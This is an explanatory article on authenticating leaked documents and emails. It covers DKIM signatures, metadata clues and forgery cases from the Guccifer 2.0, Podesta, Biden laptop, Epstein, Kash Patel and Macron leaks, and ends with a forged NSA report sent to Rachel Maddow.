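At the end of August 2016, The Philadelphia Inquirer published speculation that Russian operatives might release edited documents from the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the party's governing body, just before the US election. Someone may already have released edited documents in a small way on 15 June, when a self-described hacker called Guccifer 2.0 published the first of the Democrats' stolen files and sent The Smoking Gun, an investigative news site, a few documents marked "CONFIDENTIAL".

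*Inside story*, an Associated Press investigation (Satter, Donn and Day, 2017), quotes a former DNC official who said the word was not in the original of the first published document. He also said the file came from the inbox of John Podesta, Clinton's campaign chairman, not from the DNC as Guccifer 2.0 had claimed. According to the Associated Press, Guccifer 2.0 had added the word to attract reporters.

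The claim about the label rests on this one official, whom the reporters did not name because he had no authority to speak to the press. It is plausible and could be checked against a reference copy. If the file did come from Podesta's inbox, an unmarked version may be among the emails that WikiLeaks began publishing that October. An editor's note in the Daily Herald's *How the Russians hacked the Democrats' emails* disclosed that one of the three reporters, Raphael Satter, is David Satter's son. That gives him a personal connection to Russian hacking, but hardly a motive to invent the claim about the label.

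The stamp would not have changed any facts in the document, so fact-checking the contents would not have caught it. According to emptywheel's *On Metadata and Manipulation* (2017), it made the file look more valuable than it was and was at least the fifth deception in those first documents. The others include the false claim about where the documents came from and several metadata entries, one of which gave the name Felix Edmundovich, after Felix Dzerzhinsky, the founder of the Soviet secret police.

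Analysts spotted some of these entries on the day of the release and took them for a careless hacker's mistakes. One commentator, emptywheel, argues that they were deliberate, perhaps to taunt the investigators, though some may still have been mistakes. This possibility is a weakness of metadata checks, because an examiner who correctly finds a trace of editing must still work out whether somebody left it on purpose.

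### Emails made from pieces of real ones

Reference copies can sometimes show that a message never had an original. In 2016 American intelligence agencies held emails that appeared to come from Leonard Benardo of the Open Society Foundations. One, dated 27 July, stated that Hillary Clinton had approved a plan "about Trump and Russian hackers hampering U.S. elections". It was in a document attached to a Russian intelligence report, so it had never been part of a published leak. John Durham, the special counsel who reviewed the FBI's inquiry into Donald Trump's campaign and Russia, examined the emails and discussed them in an annex to his report, which the government declassified on 31 July 2025 (CIA, 2025).

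California Insider's *Declassified report sheds new light on Clinton plan emails* reports that Durham's investigators obtained emails from the Open Society Foundations and other think tanks. Their best assessment was that the messages of 25 and 27 July were, in the words of the annex, "ultimately a composite" of several emails that Russian intelligence had stolen from American think tanks. A search for the 27 July email would have found nothing, but a sceptic could have said the email had been deleted. Finding its pieces in other documents is much stronger evidence of forgery, because it explains where the text came from.

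The result is weaker evidence about whether the plan existed. Washington Examiner's *How Soros is entangled in the Russiagate scheme* quotes the annex as saying, after a review of other messages, that the Clinton campaign "might have wanted or expected" the FBI or other agencies to help by opening an investigation. Exposing a forged email removes one piece of evidence for a claim, which then has to be judged on the remaining evidence.

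## Signed email, from the Podesta messages to Epstein's inbox

The emails attributed to Leonard Benardo reached American investigators as text inside a Russian intelligence document, so Durham's team had to search other people's archives for the original sentences. An email in its original electronic form often carries a DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) signature, which lets anyone who has the message check its wording without such a search, even if the owner refuses to help. Journalists have relied on these signatures in several well-known email leaks since 2016.

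Email servers could once send messages under any name, which helped spammers. Matthew Green, the Johns Hopkins cryptographer who examined the Biden drive for The Washington Post, explains on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that DKIM was designed only to let a receiving server confirm where a message came from. That takes minutes, or a few days at most, but the signatures stay in the mailbox afterwards, and anyone who steals the mailbox gets them too.

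### How a server signs and a reader checks

*DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) sets out the procedure that mail servers follow. The server first puts the message into a standard form, so that small changes in transit, such as an extra space, need not affect the result. It then runs the body, including attachments, through a hash function, which turns text of any length into a number of fixed length. Changing one character of the standardized text changes the number completely.

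The server writes this number into a new header line, along with its domain name, a label for the key it is using, and a list of the other headers it has chosen to cover, usually including the sender, recipient, subject and date. It hashes those headers together with the new line, signs the result with its secret key, and adds the signature. The public key is published in the domain name system, the internet's public directory of names and addresses. Anyone can check the message by reading the domain and label from it, looking up the key, recomputing both hashes from their own copy, and comparing them with the ones the server signed.

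A toy example with tiny numbers shows why one changed word is enough to break a signature. To sign the message "meet Monday", the server numbers the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26, adds them up, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33 as the hash. The letters add up to 115, so the hash is 16. The server's secret key is 7, so it calculates 16⁷, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 25, as the signature. The public key is 3, so a checker calculates 25³, or 15,625, and divides by 33. The remainder is 16, which matches the hash of the message.

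Now suppose somebody has changed the leaked copy to "meet Friday". Its letters add up to 106, so its hash is 7. The signature still gives 16, so the check fails. To pass, the forger would need a signature for 7, which only the holder of the secret key can make.

With numbers this small, the forger could look for another sentence whose letters also give 16, or notice that 33 is 3 × 11 and work out the secret key from those two factors. Real DKIM blocks the first method with a hash that has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. It makes the second very hard by replacing 33 with a number usually 1,024 or 2,048 binary digits long, which nobody has a practical way to factor. The signature doesn't depend on writing style, so imitating the sender's style with an AI model doesn't help the forger produce one.

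Software can check the signature on every email in a cache, whereas a newsroom that reads 500 files out of 20,000 can miss a forgery in the others. If someone has altered a message, it will be among the emails whose signatures are missing or don't verify.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A DKIM signature comes from a domain, such as gmail.com, rather than from the person who typed the message. The domain's server signs whatever a logged-in user sends, so the thieves who had David Satter's password could have sent new messages from his account with valid signatures. Someone who runs a mail server can do the same for every address on it, as one administrator pointed out in the comments on Green's post.

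Old messages are harder to forge this way, because a thief who gets into an account today can't make the server sign a message with a key that the provider retired years ago. The key therefore gives a rough date for a message, though sometimes a very rough one. Green complains that Google used a single key from 2012 to 2016. Servers can also add the time of signing, which gives a more precise date.

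The strength of the evidence also depends on whose server signed the email. The Washington Post's experts were thinking of Burisma, the Ukrainian gas company on whose board Hunter Biden sat, when they warned about stolen keys. Area 1 Security, a security company, had reported that hackers broke into Burisma, but the experts still thought Burisma's signed messages were probably authentic. As emptywheel points out, forged messages could have reached the laptop only if it connected to Burisma's server again after the break-in. The experts thought Google's key was much less likely to have been stolen.

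A checker must also compare the signing domain with the sender address shown to the reader. Crocker and colleagues do not require the two to match, since companies often pay a mailing service to send their newsletters, and the service may sign under its own name. A valid signature from an unrelated domain is no evidence that the displayed sender had anything to do with the message.

A valid signature doesn't establish whether a message is true or what it meant. Robert Graham, a security researcher who verified one of the Biden emails, wrote that the meeting it mentioned might have been a secret conspiracy or a handshake at a Washington party. Each signature also covers only one message, so the remaining emails in a cache will still pass verification if half are missing.

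### When a genuine email cannot be checked

Printing an email removes its signature, which is stored in the hidden headers. When the New York Post published its first story from the Biden laptop on 14 October 2020, it showed the main email as a PDF without those headers. Graham pointed out the same day, in Errata Security's *Yes, we can validate leaked emails* (2020), that anyone able to export a message as a PDF can also save its raw source, with the signature intact. He took the omission to mean that nobody with basic computer skills had worked on the story.

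Converting emails to PDF can also change their words. In February 2026 a widely shared post claimed that a 2013 email to Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender, described a nine-year-old girl from Brazil. According to Lead Stories (2026), a fact-checking site, the email was about a 19-year-old. The file came from the US Justice Department's release of Epstein documents, and the conversion had garbled some of the text. Anyone with the raw message could have quickly checked the age.

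Crocker and colleagues advise companies that change their signing keys to remove the old ones from the public directory after a transition period. This is good practice for mail in transit, but a reporter with a 2014 email may then have no key to check it against. This hardly matters for Gmail, because many people have kept copies of its old keys. A small company's old key may survive in one person's archive or not at all, and a reporter who finds only one copy has to ask how the archivist got it.

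A failed check does not by itself show that an email was forged. Mailing lists add footers and some servers rewrite messages in transit, which can break a signature, and many companies did not sign their mail for years. A failure is more suspicious when the sender's other messages from the same period verify. Suppose a reporter thinks there is one chance in a thousand that a given email is forged. If 99% of that provider's genuine messages from the same year verify and this one does not, the chance of forgery rises to about 9%. If only 45% verify, it rises to only about one in 550. A reporter who writes that an email "could not be verified" should also say what share of the provider's genuine messages from that year do verify.

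A message can also pass the check when part of it is unsigned. The standard lets a server state, in an optional length tag, how many characters of the body its signature covers. If the body is longer than that, someone else may have added the rest, and the check will still succeed. Few messages carry the tag, though some from very large companies have. An examiner should look for it and treat only the covered part as verified.

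Some old keys were so short that others could work them out. In 2012 the researcher Zachary Harris found Google and several other companies signing with 512-bit keys. Green writes that Harris showed that rented computers could crack such a key in hours, and that he forged emails from Google's founders to prove it. The standard already required companies to use at least 1,024 bits for any key they meant to keep, but it also required receiving servers to accept 512. The companies soon moved to longer keys, but anyone can now crack an old 512-bit key and sign a message that appears to come from the years when it was in use. The forged message will pass the signature check, so the examiner also has to look at the length of the key.

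### From Podesta to the Biden laptop

When WikiLeaks began publishing John Podesta's emails in October 2016, it put the DKIM result on each message's page and explained the method to journalists on a separate page. WikiLeaks needed this check because it would not say where the emails came from. Readers who distrusted both WikiLeaks and the thieves could still verify a signed message, since neither had Google's signing key. WikiLeaks ran the same check on the emails from Emmanuel Macron's campaign in 2017.

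If an unstamped version of Guccifer 2.0's "CONFIDENTIAL" document is attached to a signed email in Podesta's mailbox, the signature authenticates that version too, because it covers attachments.

Other newsrooms adopted the method. Green lists ProPublica, which in 2017 verified emails that Donald Trump's personal lawyer had sent to a critic, and the Associated Press, which in 2018 verified leaked emails of a Russian lawyer connected to Donald Trump Jr. The Associated Press has since published its own verification tool. These were small sets of messages, and in such cases an editor can learn nearly everything they need to know about a document's wording from its signature.

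Vadym Pozharskyi, an adviser to Burisma, had apparently sent the Biden email to Hunter Biden in April 2015, thanking him for an introduction to his father, Joe Biden. Two weeks after the New York Post showed the email as a PDF, Graham checked the original file, which the Daily Caller, a conservative news site, had given him. He found a valid signature covering the sender, recipient, subject, date and body. The Daily Caller then called the email "unquestionably authentic".

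Ford (2020), in *What 'DKIM' Verification Of Hunter Biden Email Proves*, considered this a stretch, because a valid signature can't show who controlled either account. An impostor could in theory have opened an account in Pozharskyi's name. Graham had considered this and found it very unlikely, since somebody would have had to send Biden well-informed fake messages in 2015 in the hope of stealing them back before some later election. He added that such a sophisticated plotter could have written a better email. His argument is good and works for most old signed mail, because the forger would have had to start years before anyone had a reason to.

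The Washington Post commissioned a larger examination, which verified about 22,000 of nearly 129,000 emails. Green and Jake Williams worked separately and agreed on the signed messages, but they called their results on the drive as a whole largely inconclusive. DKIM covers only email, and the drive's 286,000 files also included photos, chat logs and documents. Williams could authenticate fewer than 10% of the files. Supporters of the laptop story cited the 22,000 and opponents cited the remainder as though it were suspect, but neither figure shows whether a particular email is genuine.

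One of the analysts who examined another copy for CBS News said that the volume of data would be "difficult, if not impossible, to fabricate". This is evidence against the whole archive being invented, but it doesn't rule out a few planted files.

### Epstein's inbox

In September 2025 Bloomberg News reported on more than 18,000 emails from Epstein's personal Yahoo account. The reporters used several checks and had four outside experts review their methods. Bloomberg News (2025) says its checks "strongly authenticated a portion of the emails", found no meaningful evidence of fakery, and showed that someone had deleted some emails.

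For the years 2013 to 2022, when signatures were common in the inbox, the reporters could validate roughly 45% of the messages. The share rose from about 20% in 2013 to nearly two thirds in 2020 as more senders adopted DKIM. In 55% of the validated messages, the signing domain corresponded to the visible sender's domain. In the others, the signature came from mailing services and similar companies, which the reporters identified by hand. So for about a quarter of the mail from those years, a signature from the visible sender's own domain authenticates the wording.

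Traffic on the account peaked earlier, between 2005 and 2008, according to Bloomberg News' *Takeaways From Jeffrey Epstein and Ghislaine Maxwell’s Emails* (2025). The first DKIM standard, Allman's *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (2007), came out in May 2007 and took years to spread. One of Bloomberg's main findings was that Epstein and Maxwell, his long-time associate, exchanged about 203 emails in the first half of 2008, which contradicted what she had said about their relationship. Almost nobody signed email when most of that correspondence was written, so the most important messages are also the hardest to confirm cryptographically.

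For this older mail the reporters studied other header data, according to their explanation quoted in *How Bloomberg reported on the Epstein emails* (Roush, 2025). Receiving servers often record the results of their checks in a message when it arrives, and fewer than 1% of the recorded results were failures. The reporters examined the failures by hand and found nothing suspicious. No message recorded a type of check that did not yet exist at its supposed date, and in spot checks the layout of the headers matched what each provider used at the time.

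The reporters admit that a forger can edit headers, but argue that it would be hard to produce so many messages with such consistent data across two decades. They are right about an invented archive, but someone who only wants to change a sentence in a real 2006 email can leave its genuine, consistent headers alone. The useful evidence for detecting that kind of forgery is outside the mailbox, and the reporters did use it when they compared the emails with public information and interviewed people involved.

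### Kash Patel's mailbox

On 27 March 2026 a group called Handala published photographs, a résumé and emails from the personal account of Kash Patel, the FBI director. Handala calls itself a pro-Palestinian hacking group, and researchers associate it with Iran's intelligence ministry. In July 2025 it had published identity papers and intimate photographs of journalists at Iran International, a Farsi-language broadcaster. RRM Canada's *Iran-linked hacker group doxes journalists and amplifies leaked information through AI chatbots* found that six popular chatbots described that leak when asked, sometimes repeating Handala's unverified accusations against the broadcaster.

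Winter and Vicens (2026), reporting for Reuters, could not immediately authenticate the Patel emails. The sample they reviewed seemed to mix personal and work correspondence from 2010 to 2019. Reuters found that the Gmail address matched one linked to Patel in records from earlier data breaches, according to The Deep Dive's *Kash's Cache*. The match is weak evidence that the messages are authentic, since a forger could have found the address in the same records.

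Engadget's *Kash Patel's personal email account was accessed by hackers linked to Iran* reports that the news site TechCrunch examined the headers and found that several emails carried a cryptographic signature linking them to Patel's account. Those signatures show that the thieves had real mail from the account, but the published sample had more than 300 emails, and most of them remain untested. Google was still using 512-bit keys in 2012, so anybody may now be able to forge a valid signature on the oldest of these emails.

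The Justice Department admitted to Reuters that hackers had got into the account and said the documents appeared authentic, according to The Record's *FBI confirms theft of director’s personal emails by Iran-linked hacking group*. This counts for more than Clearstream's denial would have, because the department had reason to wish the leak were fake. Still, an official who says a cache appears authentic has probably not compared each file with the original.

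Handala's description of the leak was less reliable than the files. The group claimed to have brought down the FBI's "impenetrable" systems and released classified files. TechRepublic's *Iran-Linked Hackers Breach FBI Director Kash Patel’s Email, Leak Messages Online* found no evidence that the hackers had entered any FBI system and judged the claim about classified files likely exaggerated. The bureau said the material was old and contained no government information. The Deep Dive adds that officials have not confirmed the most widely shared claim, which tied Patel to an adult-site profile with the same username as an alias in the leak. A signature on a leaked email can't support a claim about an account elsewhere, even if the leak makes that claim easier to believe.

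### The case for publishing old keys

Green thinks outsiders should not be able to verify leaked email this way. In 2020, after Graham's check of the Pozharskyi email, he asked Google to change its DKIM keys every few weeks and publish each secret key once it was out of use. Anyone could then sign a false message with an old key, so an old signature would no longer prove that an email was genuine, and the owner of a stolen email could plausibly deny it. New mail would be as safe from spammers as before, because receiving servers check a message's signature when it arrives.

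Green argues that people never asked for permanent proof of everything they wrote, and that this proof encourages thieves to steal mailboxes by making the contents easier to publish or use for blackmail. So far the victims have mostly been politicians, whom many readers were happy to see exposed, but he expects others to become victims too. He adds that intruders may already have secretly stolen some old keys, which would let them forge mail that everybody else would trust. Anyone who wants a lasting signature can add one with tools made for that purpose.

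The comments under his post include some good objections. One reader wrote that there is no evidence that DKIM has led to more theft, and that a check open to everybody protects people from blackmail with forged emails. Another compared the plan to telling people to avoid banks because banks attract robbers. A third worried that the public would keep trusting signatures after the keys were published, making forgeries more persuasive. A commenter who said he had co-written DKIM called the lasting signature "a nice accident".

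For forged documents inside leaks, the strongest objection to publishing old signing keys is that it would weaken the victim's defence. If thieves alter an email before publishing it, the owner can release the signed original, and nobody has to take the owner's word for anything. Open Society Foundations staff had to vouch for their own papers, and only an accidental second leak put the matter beyond reasonable dispute. A signed original would have done so at once. If the old keys were public, the owner could have forged the "original" as easily as the thieves could have forged the altered copy. This defence does require the owner to reveal a private message, although newer kinds of proof can confirm a signature while hiding part of the text.

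The balance between the two sides depends on how often thieves publish genuine emails and how often they publish altered ones. In the known cases, genuine emails are far more common, which favours Green. But altered ones may be rare partly because signatures make them easy to expose. CyberBerkut edited reports and budgets, which carry no signature.

Green acknowledges that his plan doesn't protect emails that thieves publish before the provider releases the key, and that a determined recipient could register each message with a public timestamping service to prove later that it existed before the release. He considers these limits minor, because the main danger is a thief who opens an old mailbox today and finds ten years of signed mail. He and his colleagues Mike Specter and Sunoo Park have also proposed a longer-term replacement for DKIM's signatures.

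Google does not appear to have published its old keys, as Green asked. If it had, TechCrunch could not have used the signatures on Patel's emails as evidence in March 2026. Less than a year and a half after writing his post, Green himself used old signatures to authenticate the Biden emails, which he could do partly because Google had not published the keys. People who run their own mail servers can adopt his plan with a ready-made script.

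### The keys and the codebreakers

Advances in codebreaking could make old signatures worthless even if no provider publishes a key. The DKIM standard relies on RSA, which is secure only while it is hard to split a large number (33 in the toy example) into its two prime factors. Several results in 2026 bear on how long this will stay hard.

On 14 July, Heinrichs and Januszewski, in *cuda-mpqs*, factored a 512-bit challenge number entirely on graphics processors. This doesn't affect modern keys, but it confirms that the oldest signed mail has little protection left. On 3 September, Eric Lu, an engineer, factored RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number, and announced it by posting one of the two factors on social media. The previous record dated from February 2020, according to Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*. In *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke*, Scientific American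 asked whether Lu had really used "good old paper and pencil", as he said, but anyone can check the factor by division.

Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take about ten billion times as much effort as factoring RSA-260. The 1,024-bit keys that many mail servers adopted after 2012 are much weaker. On the usual scale they have a strength of about 80 bits, compared with 74 for RSA-260. Each bit doubles the work, so breaking one would take roughly 64 times as much effort as factoring RSA-260. That is expensive, but a government that wanted to plant a signed email in a leak might consider it.

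Quantum computers threaten the longer keys. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that could factor a 2,048-bit number with fewer than 100,000 physical qubits, the basic components of a quantum computer. The machine has not been built, and Cook notes that existing quantum computers cannot factor even 21 without cheating.

AI has also begun to help researchers find weaknesses in signature schemes. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that one of its researchers had used its Mythos Preview model to find an attack on HAWK, a newer scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack halves the effective length of HAWK's keys. It does not affect RSA, and the DKIM standard does not use HAWK. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), welcomed the timing because engineers are now choosing the schemes that will replace RSA and would rather learn of a flaw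 before they adopt a scheme.

A new signature scheme will protect only mail signed with it. Emails from 2015 will still have RSA signatures, and once somebody can break those keys, a forger will be able to produce a 2015 email that passes every check. Copies made public before then, such as the Podesta messages that WikiLeaks published in 2016, will keep their value as evidence. A newsroom with an unpublished archive can get much the same protection by registering a hash of the archive with a timestamping service now, which reveals nothing about the contents.

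## The Macron campaign leak, 2017: fakes alleged two days before a vote

Files that hackers had stolen from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign appeared on the evening of Friday 5 May 2017. French voters had less than two days to assess them before choosing on Sunday between Macron, a centrist, and Marine Le Pen of the far-right National Front. Within hours the campaign announced that somebody had mixed fakes with the genuine documents, but MPR News' *In long-feared twist, online leak rattles French campaign* (2017) noted that the campaign gave no examples. Signatures confirmed more than 21,000 of the stolen emails, but not until twelve weeks after the election.

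### Forged papers before the debate

On the Wednesday, two hours before the candidates' last televised debate, an anonymous user had already posted two documents on 4chan, an English-language message board. One was a contract dated 2012 for an account in the tax haven of Saint Kitts and Nevis. The other was a 2015 fax that connected the account with the Cayman Islands. The user hoped that a hashtag about them would spread during the debate and put people off voting for Macron. Near the end of the debate, Le Pen said she hoped nobody would discover that Macron had an account in the Bahamas.

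*Did Emmanuel Macron open an offshore account* (2017), by CrossCheck, a joint fact-checking project of 37 French newsrooms, set out the case against the papers. Financial authorities in Saint Kitts and Nevis had told The Wall Street Journal that La Providence, the company named in the papers, was not registered there. The fax gave the wrong web address, postal code and fax number for the bank. Macron's signature did not match the one in his election programme, and a specialist in offshore contracts said that owners of such accounts never sign these papers because they want to stay anonymous. Somebody had scanned both documents on the morning of the debate. Software that extracts images from PDFs found three in the signature page and three in the fax, but a plain scan of either should contain only one.

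The company register and the bank's contact details are the strongest evidence, because they don't depend on how well the forger made the page. The signature and the scan date are weaker, since signatures vary and anybody can scan an old contract. The Bulgarian investigative site Bivol found that the forger had used two professional Canon scanners, one costing over $100,000, and concluded that this was no amateur's work. But Mounir Mahjoubi, who ran the campaign's digital team, called the result "amateurish fake news". The expensive scanner shows little beyond the forger's access to a large office.

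These papers were never part of the archive that appeared on the Friday. Media Manipulation Casebook's *#MacronLeaks* confuses the two by describing the Wednesday post as a link to nine gigabytes of files, and a reader would conclude that reporters had proved the archive contained forged bank papers. Jeangène Vilmer (2019) keeps them apart in *The “Macron Leaks” Operation*, the fullest account of the affair, which a research institute of the French armed forces ministry published jointly with the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. He argues that the same people were behind both, because the 4chan user promised on the Friday morning that more was coming. But the user promised bank-transfer logs, which is a poor description of staff email, and the later post came from an American internet address, while the earlier one came from a Latvian address.

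### Four minutes before the silence

A user called EMLEAKS posted links to the archive at 7.59 p.m., and WikiLeaks brought it to wide attention an hour and a half later. The download was 9.2 gigabytes, or 15 once unpacked. It held the emails of five people around Macron, including his speechwriter and his party's treasurer, but nothing from Macron's own accounts. WikiLeaks commented that it was "not economically feasible to fabricate the whole", which was true but did not rebut a claim that part of it was fabricated.

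At 11.56 p.m., the campaign said in a statement that hackers had taken the files some weeks earlier and that the people circulating them had added many false documents "in order to sow doubt and disinformation". The legal silence began four minutes later. For 44 hours, from midnight on Friday until the last polls close on Sunday, French law forbids candidates to make public statements and forbids anyone to spread election propaganda electronically.

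The law does not on its face stop a newspaper from reporting on a leak, but the authorities asked the press to hold back. The broadcasting regulator emailed television and radio stations that night, and the electoral commission asked all media not to report the contents, warning that discussing them could be a criminal offence punishable by jail (Euronews, 2017). Most outlets complied. Libération gave the hack prominence on its website, while the television news channels did not mention it (Fortune, 2017). Le Monde said that it would publish any revelations after investigating them, but that there was too much data to do so before the vote and that the release had been timed to affect it.

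Le Monde's reasons for not publishing the contents would have applied even if every file had been genuine, so the paper did not need to believe the campaign's claim that some were fake. The silence also had a drawback, because Twitter users kept discussing the files, in almost half a million posts within a day, while the reporters best able to say which claims were false mostly kept quiet about them.

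### What was false inside the archive

People have called many items in the leak fake, on very different grounds.

| Item in the archive | What is known | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Nine spreadsheets | Somebody re-saved them before release; nobody has shown that a figure changed | A Russian user name in the metadata |
| Folder named "Macron_201705" | Papers from 2002 that have nothing to do with Macron | Their dates and subjects |
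| Email about scrapping military aircraft for Boeings | Invented, possibly by the campaign | Comic characters among the recipients |
| Messages hinting at cocaine use | Jeangène Vilmer calls them fake | Too exaggerated to believe |
| Emails about a drug order sent to parliament | Unresolved | No signature, but a matching payment |

The spreadsheets come closest to physical evidence of tampering. Lawfare's *The Macron Leaks* (2017), by the security researcher Matt Tait, explains that whoever prepared the archive had stripped the metadata from most of the documents but failed to do so properly for nine spreadsheets. These still recorded that a user named Georgy Petrovich Roshka had edited them in a Russian version of Excel on 27 March 2017. According to Jeangène Vilmer, the Russian news site The Insider later found a Roshka on the participant list of a 2016 conference, registered as a specialist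 from a unit of the GRU, Russian military intelligence.

If the date is right, somebody had the spreadsheets for more than five weeks before the release, ample time to alter them. But opening and resaving a file can leave the same trace, and Tait wrote that it was unclear what had changed, or whether anyone had meant to change anything. Robert Graham, who later verified the Biden email, pointed out that a hacker who wanted to frame Russia would have planted this sort of name. The campaign was in the best position to settle the matter, since it presumably had the treasurer's originals. Comparing the nine spreadsheets would take an afternoon, but the campaign does not appear to have published a comparison.

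The folder of old papers misled people because its name suggested new material on Macron from May 2017. The files inside were about a SIM card maker and a Lebanese-French businessman, and dated from when Macron was a student. Twitter users were soon asking whether he was arming Islamic State. As with the "CONFIDENTIAL" stamp on the Democrats' document, checking the contents would not have revealed the deception, because they may well have been genuine.

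The drug emails appeared to show a parliamentary assistant ordering a stimulant for delivery to a deputy's office. Errata Security's *Some notes on #MacronLeak* (2017), which Graham wrote that night, reports that the parcel's tracking number looked legitimate and that a bitcoin payment matched the address, time and amount in the emails. A reader commented that the order seemed to date from three weeks after the payment. Bitcoin payments are public, so a forger could have written an email around a real payment. The emails had no signature. Graham found no evidence that they were fake, but he could not prove they were genuine.

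### The victim's own fakes

The campaign had also been making false documents. Its staff sometimes followed the links in phishing emails and typed invented user names and passwords into the thieves' fake login pages. Mahjoubi told The New York Times, in an interview that The Independent reprinted, that his team had gone further and created whole false accounts with false content, "massively", so that the thieves would have to work out which were real. He would not say what the false documents were, but he said the published files included some emails the campaign had made up, along with genuine documents, fakes by the hackers and papers stolen from various companies.

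This did little to protect the campaign. Mahjoubi said he would be happy if it wasted a single minute of the hackers' time, and The Outline noted that they still stole five entire mailboxes. It had a much larger effect on anyone trying to verify the files afterwards. In the CyberBerkut case, a false line in a published document pointed to the thieves or their publisher, since nobody else had a reason to add it. In the Macron archive, a false line could also have come from the campaign, which had its own reason to add one.

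Jeangène Vilmer's account shows how hard it is to tell the attackers' forgeries from the campaign's decoys. He lists emails mentioning masturbation among the clumsy forgeries, but later presents an absurd email on that subject, supposedly from the campaign's director of general affairs, as an example of a decoy. He also credits the campaign with the aircraft email, because two of its recipients have the names of characters by French humorists and a third, at a CIA address, has a name from a French spy comedy. This is a reasonable guess, but the jokes show only that the writer knew French popular culture, as a French prankster who handled the files before their release would have.

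A signature rules out changes by the thieves, but it doesn't rule out fakes written by the victim, whose own server may have signed them like any other mail. Decoys also weaken the evidence about who broke in. emptywheel's *Macron's False Documents* argues that the campaign's admission that it had faked content might undercut claims that Russia was responsible, and that nobody had shown that the Russian metadata was left by accident.

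*The Macron Leaks*, a commentary by Boris Toucas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, takes a more favourable view. Toucas argues that a good way to deter thieves is to make sure that confidential material becomes "obsolete or dubious if published". This may well work on thieves who expect it, but the material also becomes dubious for everybody else, including a reporter with a genuine question about campaign money and a campaign that later needs to prove what its records said. A campaign could limit the harm by registering a hash of each decoy with a timestamping service when planting it, so that it could later prove which fakes were its own.

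### What WikiLeaks could verify

On the Saturday, WikiLeaks said that it had found no fakes so far and doubted that the campaign could have checked the documents faster than WikiLeaks had, according to The Daily Beast's *Did Macron Outsmart Campaign Hackers*. WikiLeaks published its own searchable edition on 31 July. *Wikileaks Releases Emails From Macron Campaign* (Roberts, 2017) reports that the edition contained 71,848 emails with 26,506 attachments, and that WikiLeaks had verified 21,075 of the emails, or 29%, by their DKIM signatures. It included the other 50,773 "for context".

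A missing signature alone does not make an email suspect, since the copy in the sender's own mailbox usually has none. But the signed part of the archive probably contains a disproportionate share of routine mail. Tait's examples of provably genuine emails were Uber receipts, and Roberts found that newsletters made up a significant part of the archive. Companies nearly always sign such bulk mail. Graham had predicted on the first night that a scandalous email would probably lack a signature.

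WikiLeaks also claimed that "based on statistical sampling" the overwhelming majority of the unsigned emails were authentic, as IBTimes UK (2017) reported. The statement as reported included no sample size and no explanation of how anyone had judged an unsigned email to be genuine. *WikiLeaks releases 21,000 ‘verified’ Macron campaign emails*, from the Russian state broadcaster RT, quotes the closest thing to a method. Emails often come in chains, so a signed reply that quotes an earlier message can confirm that message too.

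This technique is sound because the signature covers the quoted text, so a thief who rewrote the earlier message would have created a visible mismatch. But it can't check a message that nobody answered, and an invented email is unlikely to have a reply. If WikiLeaks counted only the emails it could check this way, its sample left out the emails most likely to be forged.

Even with a perfect method of detecting forgeries, checking a random sample of 1,000 unsigned emails would have missed all of a dozen forgeries about 79% of the time. The claim that "the overwhelming majority are authentic" can be true even if every email that made news was forged.

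The claim conflicts with another estimate. Jeangène Vilmer cites the journalist Antton Rouget, who judged after a year of investigation that only about 80% of the leak was genuine. If that applied to the emails, about 14,400 would be false, nearly all of them unsigned, and they would make up more than a quarter of the unsigned emails. Even a sample of twenty unsigned emails would almost certainly have exposed that. Either WikiLeaks' sampling was worthless or, more probably, Rouget was counting something else, such as the unrelated company papers. Neither figure is a count of forgeries, and nobody seems to have published one.

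### A warning that nobody could check

Macron's campaign disputed the archive as a whole without singling out any document, so it never had to make the awkward claim Schneier had imagined, that everything in a leak is accurate except one email. It also had good reason to warn of forgeries, because forged papers about its candidate had appeared two days earlier. With minutes left before the pre-election silence, it could not have sorted tens of thousands of emails. Toucas, who credits the campaign with defeating the operation, says nobody could have told the genuine documents from the others in that time.

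The same objection applies to the warning, because voters could not test it. The campaign also had little credibility that week, since it had only recently insisted that none of its staff had been hacked. The statement blamed all the fakes on the people circulating the files. If Mahjoubi's later account is true, the campaign had made some of the fakes itself, and at least some of its staff must have known that when the statement went out.

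The worst evidence against the campaign came from one of Macron's colleagues, who later explained that the obvious fakes had "allowed us to pass off real emails as fakes". The example was an authentic message in which a manager wrote that they would have to lay off as many employees as possible after 5 May. Jeangène Vilmer tells this story in a lesson on how to gain control over leaked information and praises the campaign for moving the burden of proof onto the hackers, but the tactic is better described as false denial. Scholars call the benefit of such denials the liar's dividend, and winners rarely admit to having gained from it. The email was hardly a scandal, and Macron won with 66% of the vote after leading the polls by twenty points or more, so the denial almost certainly did not change the result. In a closer race, a campaign could have passed off a more damaging email as fake in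 the same way.

Lack of time excuses the vagueness of the first statement, but not of the next one. According to RT, Macron's party again warned the media in July of "numerous forgeries in addition to the authentic documents". WikiLeaks had by then published its signature results, and the party had had twelve weeks to check the leaked files against its originals.

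## Altered copies of secret US documents, 2017 and 2023

Once a secret document is public, a forger can use it without stealing anything. In June 2017 somebody used a report by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications, as the template for a false one. In April 2023 somebody changed the death tolls on a Pentagon slide about the war in Ukraine, a month after the real slide appeared on a gaming server. Both forgeries failed because other people could also get the genuine document.

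### The report sent to Rachel Maddow

On 5 June 2017 The Intercept published the genuine NSA report about Russian attempts to hack American voting systems. Two days later somebody sent what looked like another NSA report to the tip website of the MSNBC presenter Rachel Maddow. Glenn Greenwald, a co-founder of The Intercept, said in Democracy Now!'s *Whistleblowers Shouldn't Be Prosecuted Like Spies* that the text described the agency overhearing Donald Trump's campaign manager discussing John Podesta's emails with the Russians.

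On 6 July Maddow told her viewers that the document was a forgery and warned other newsrooms about it. Her staff had noticed misspellings, odd spacing and a wrong declassification date. The document also named the member of Trump's campaign. A real report would have used a label such as "US Citizen 1", as emptywheel's *Maddow's Forgery and Mistaken Timing* (2017) explains.

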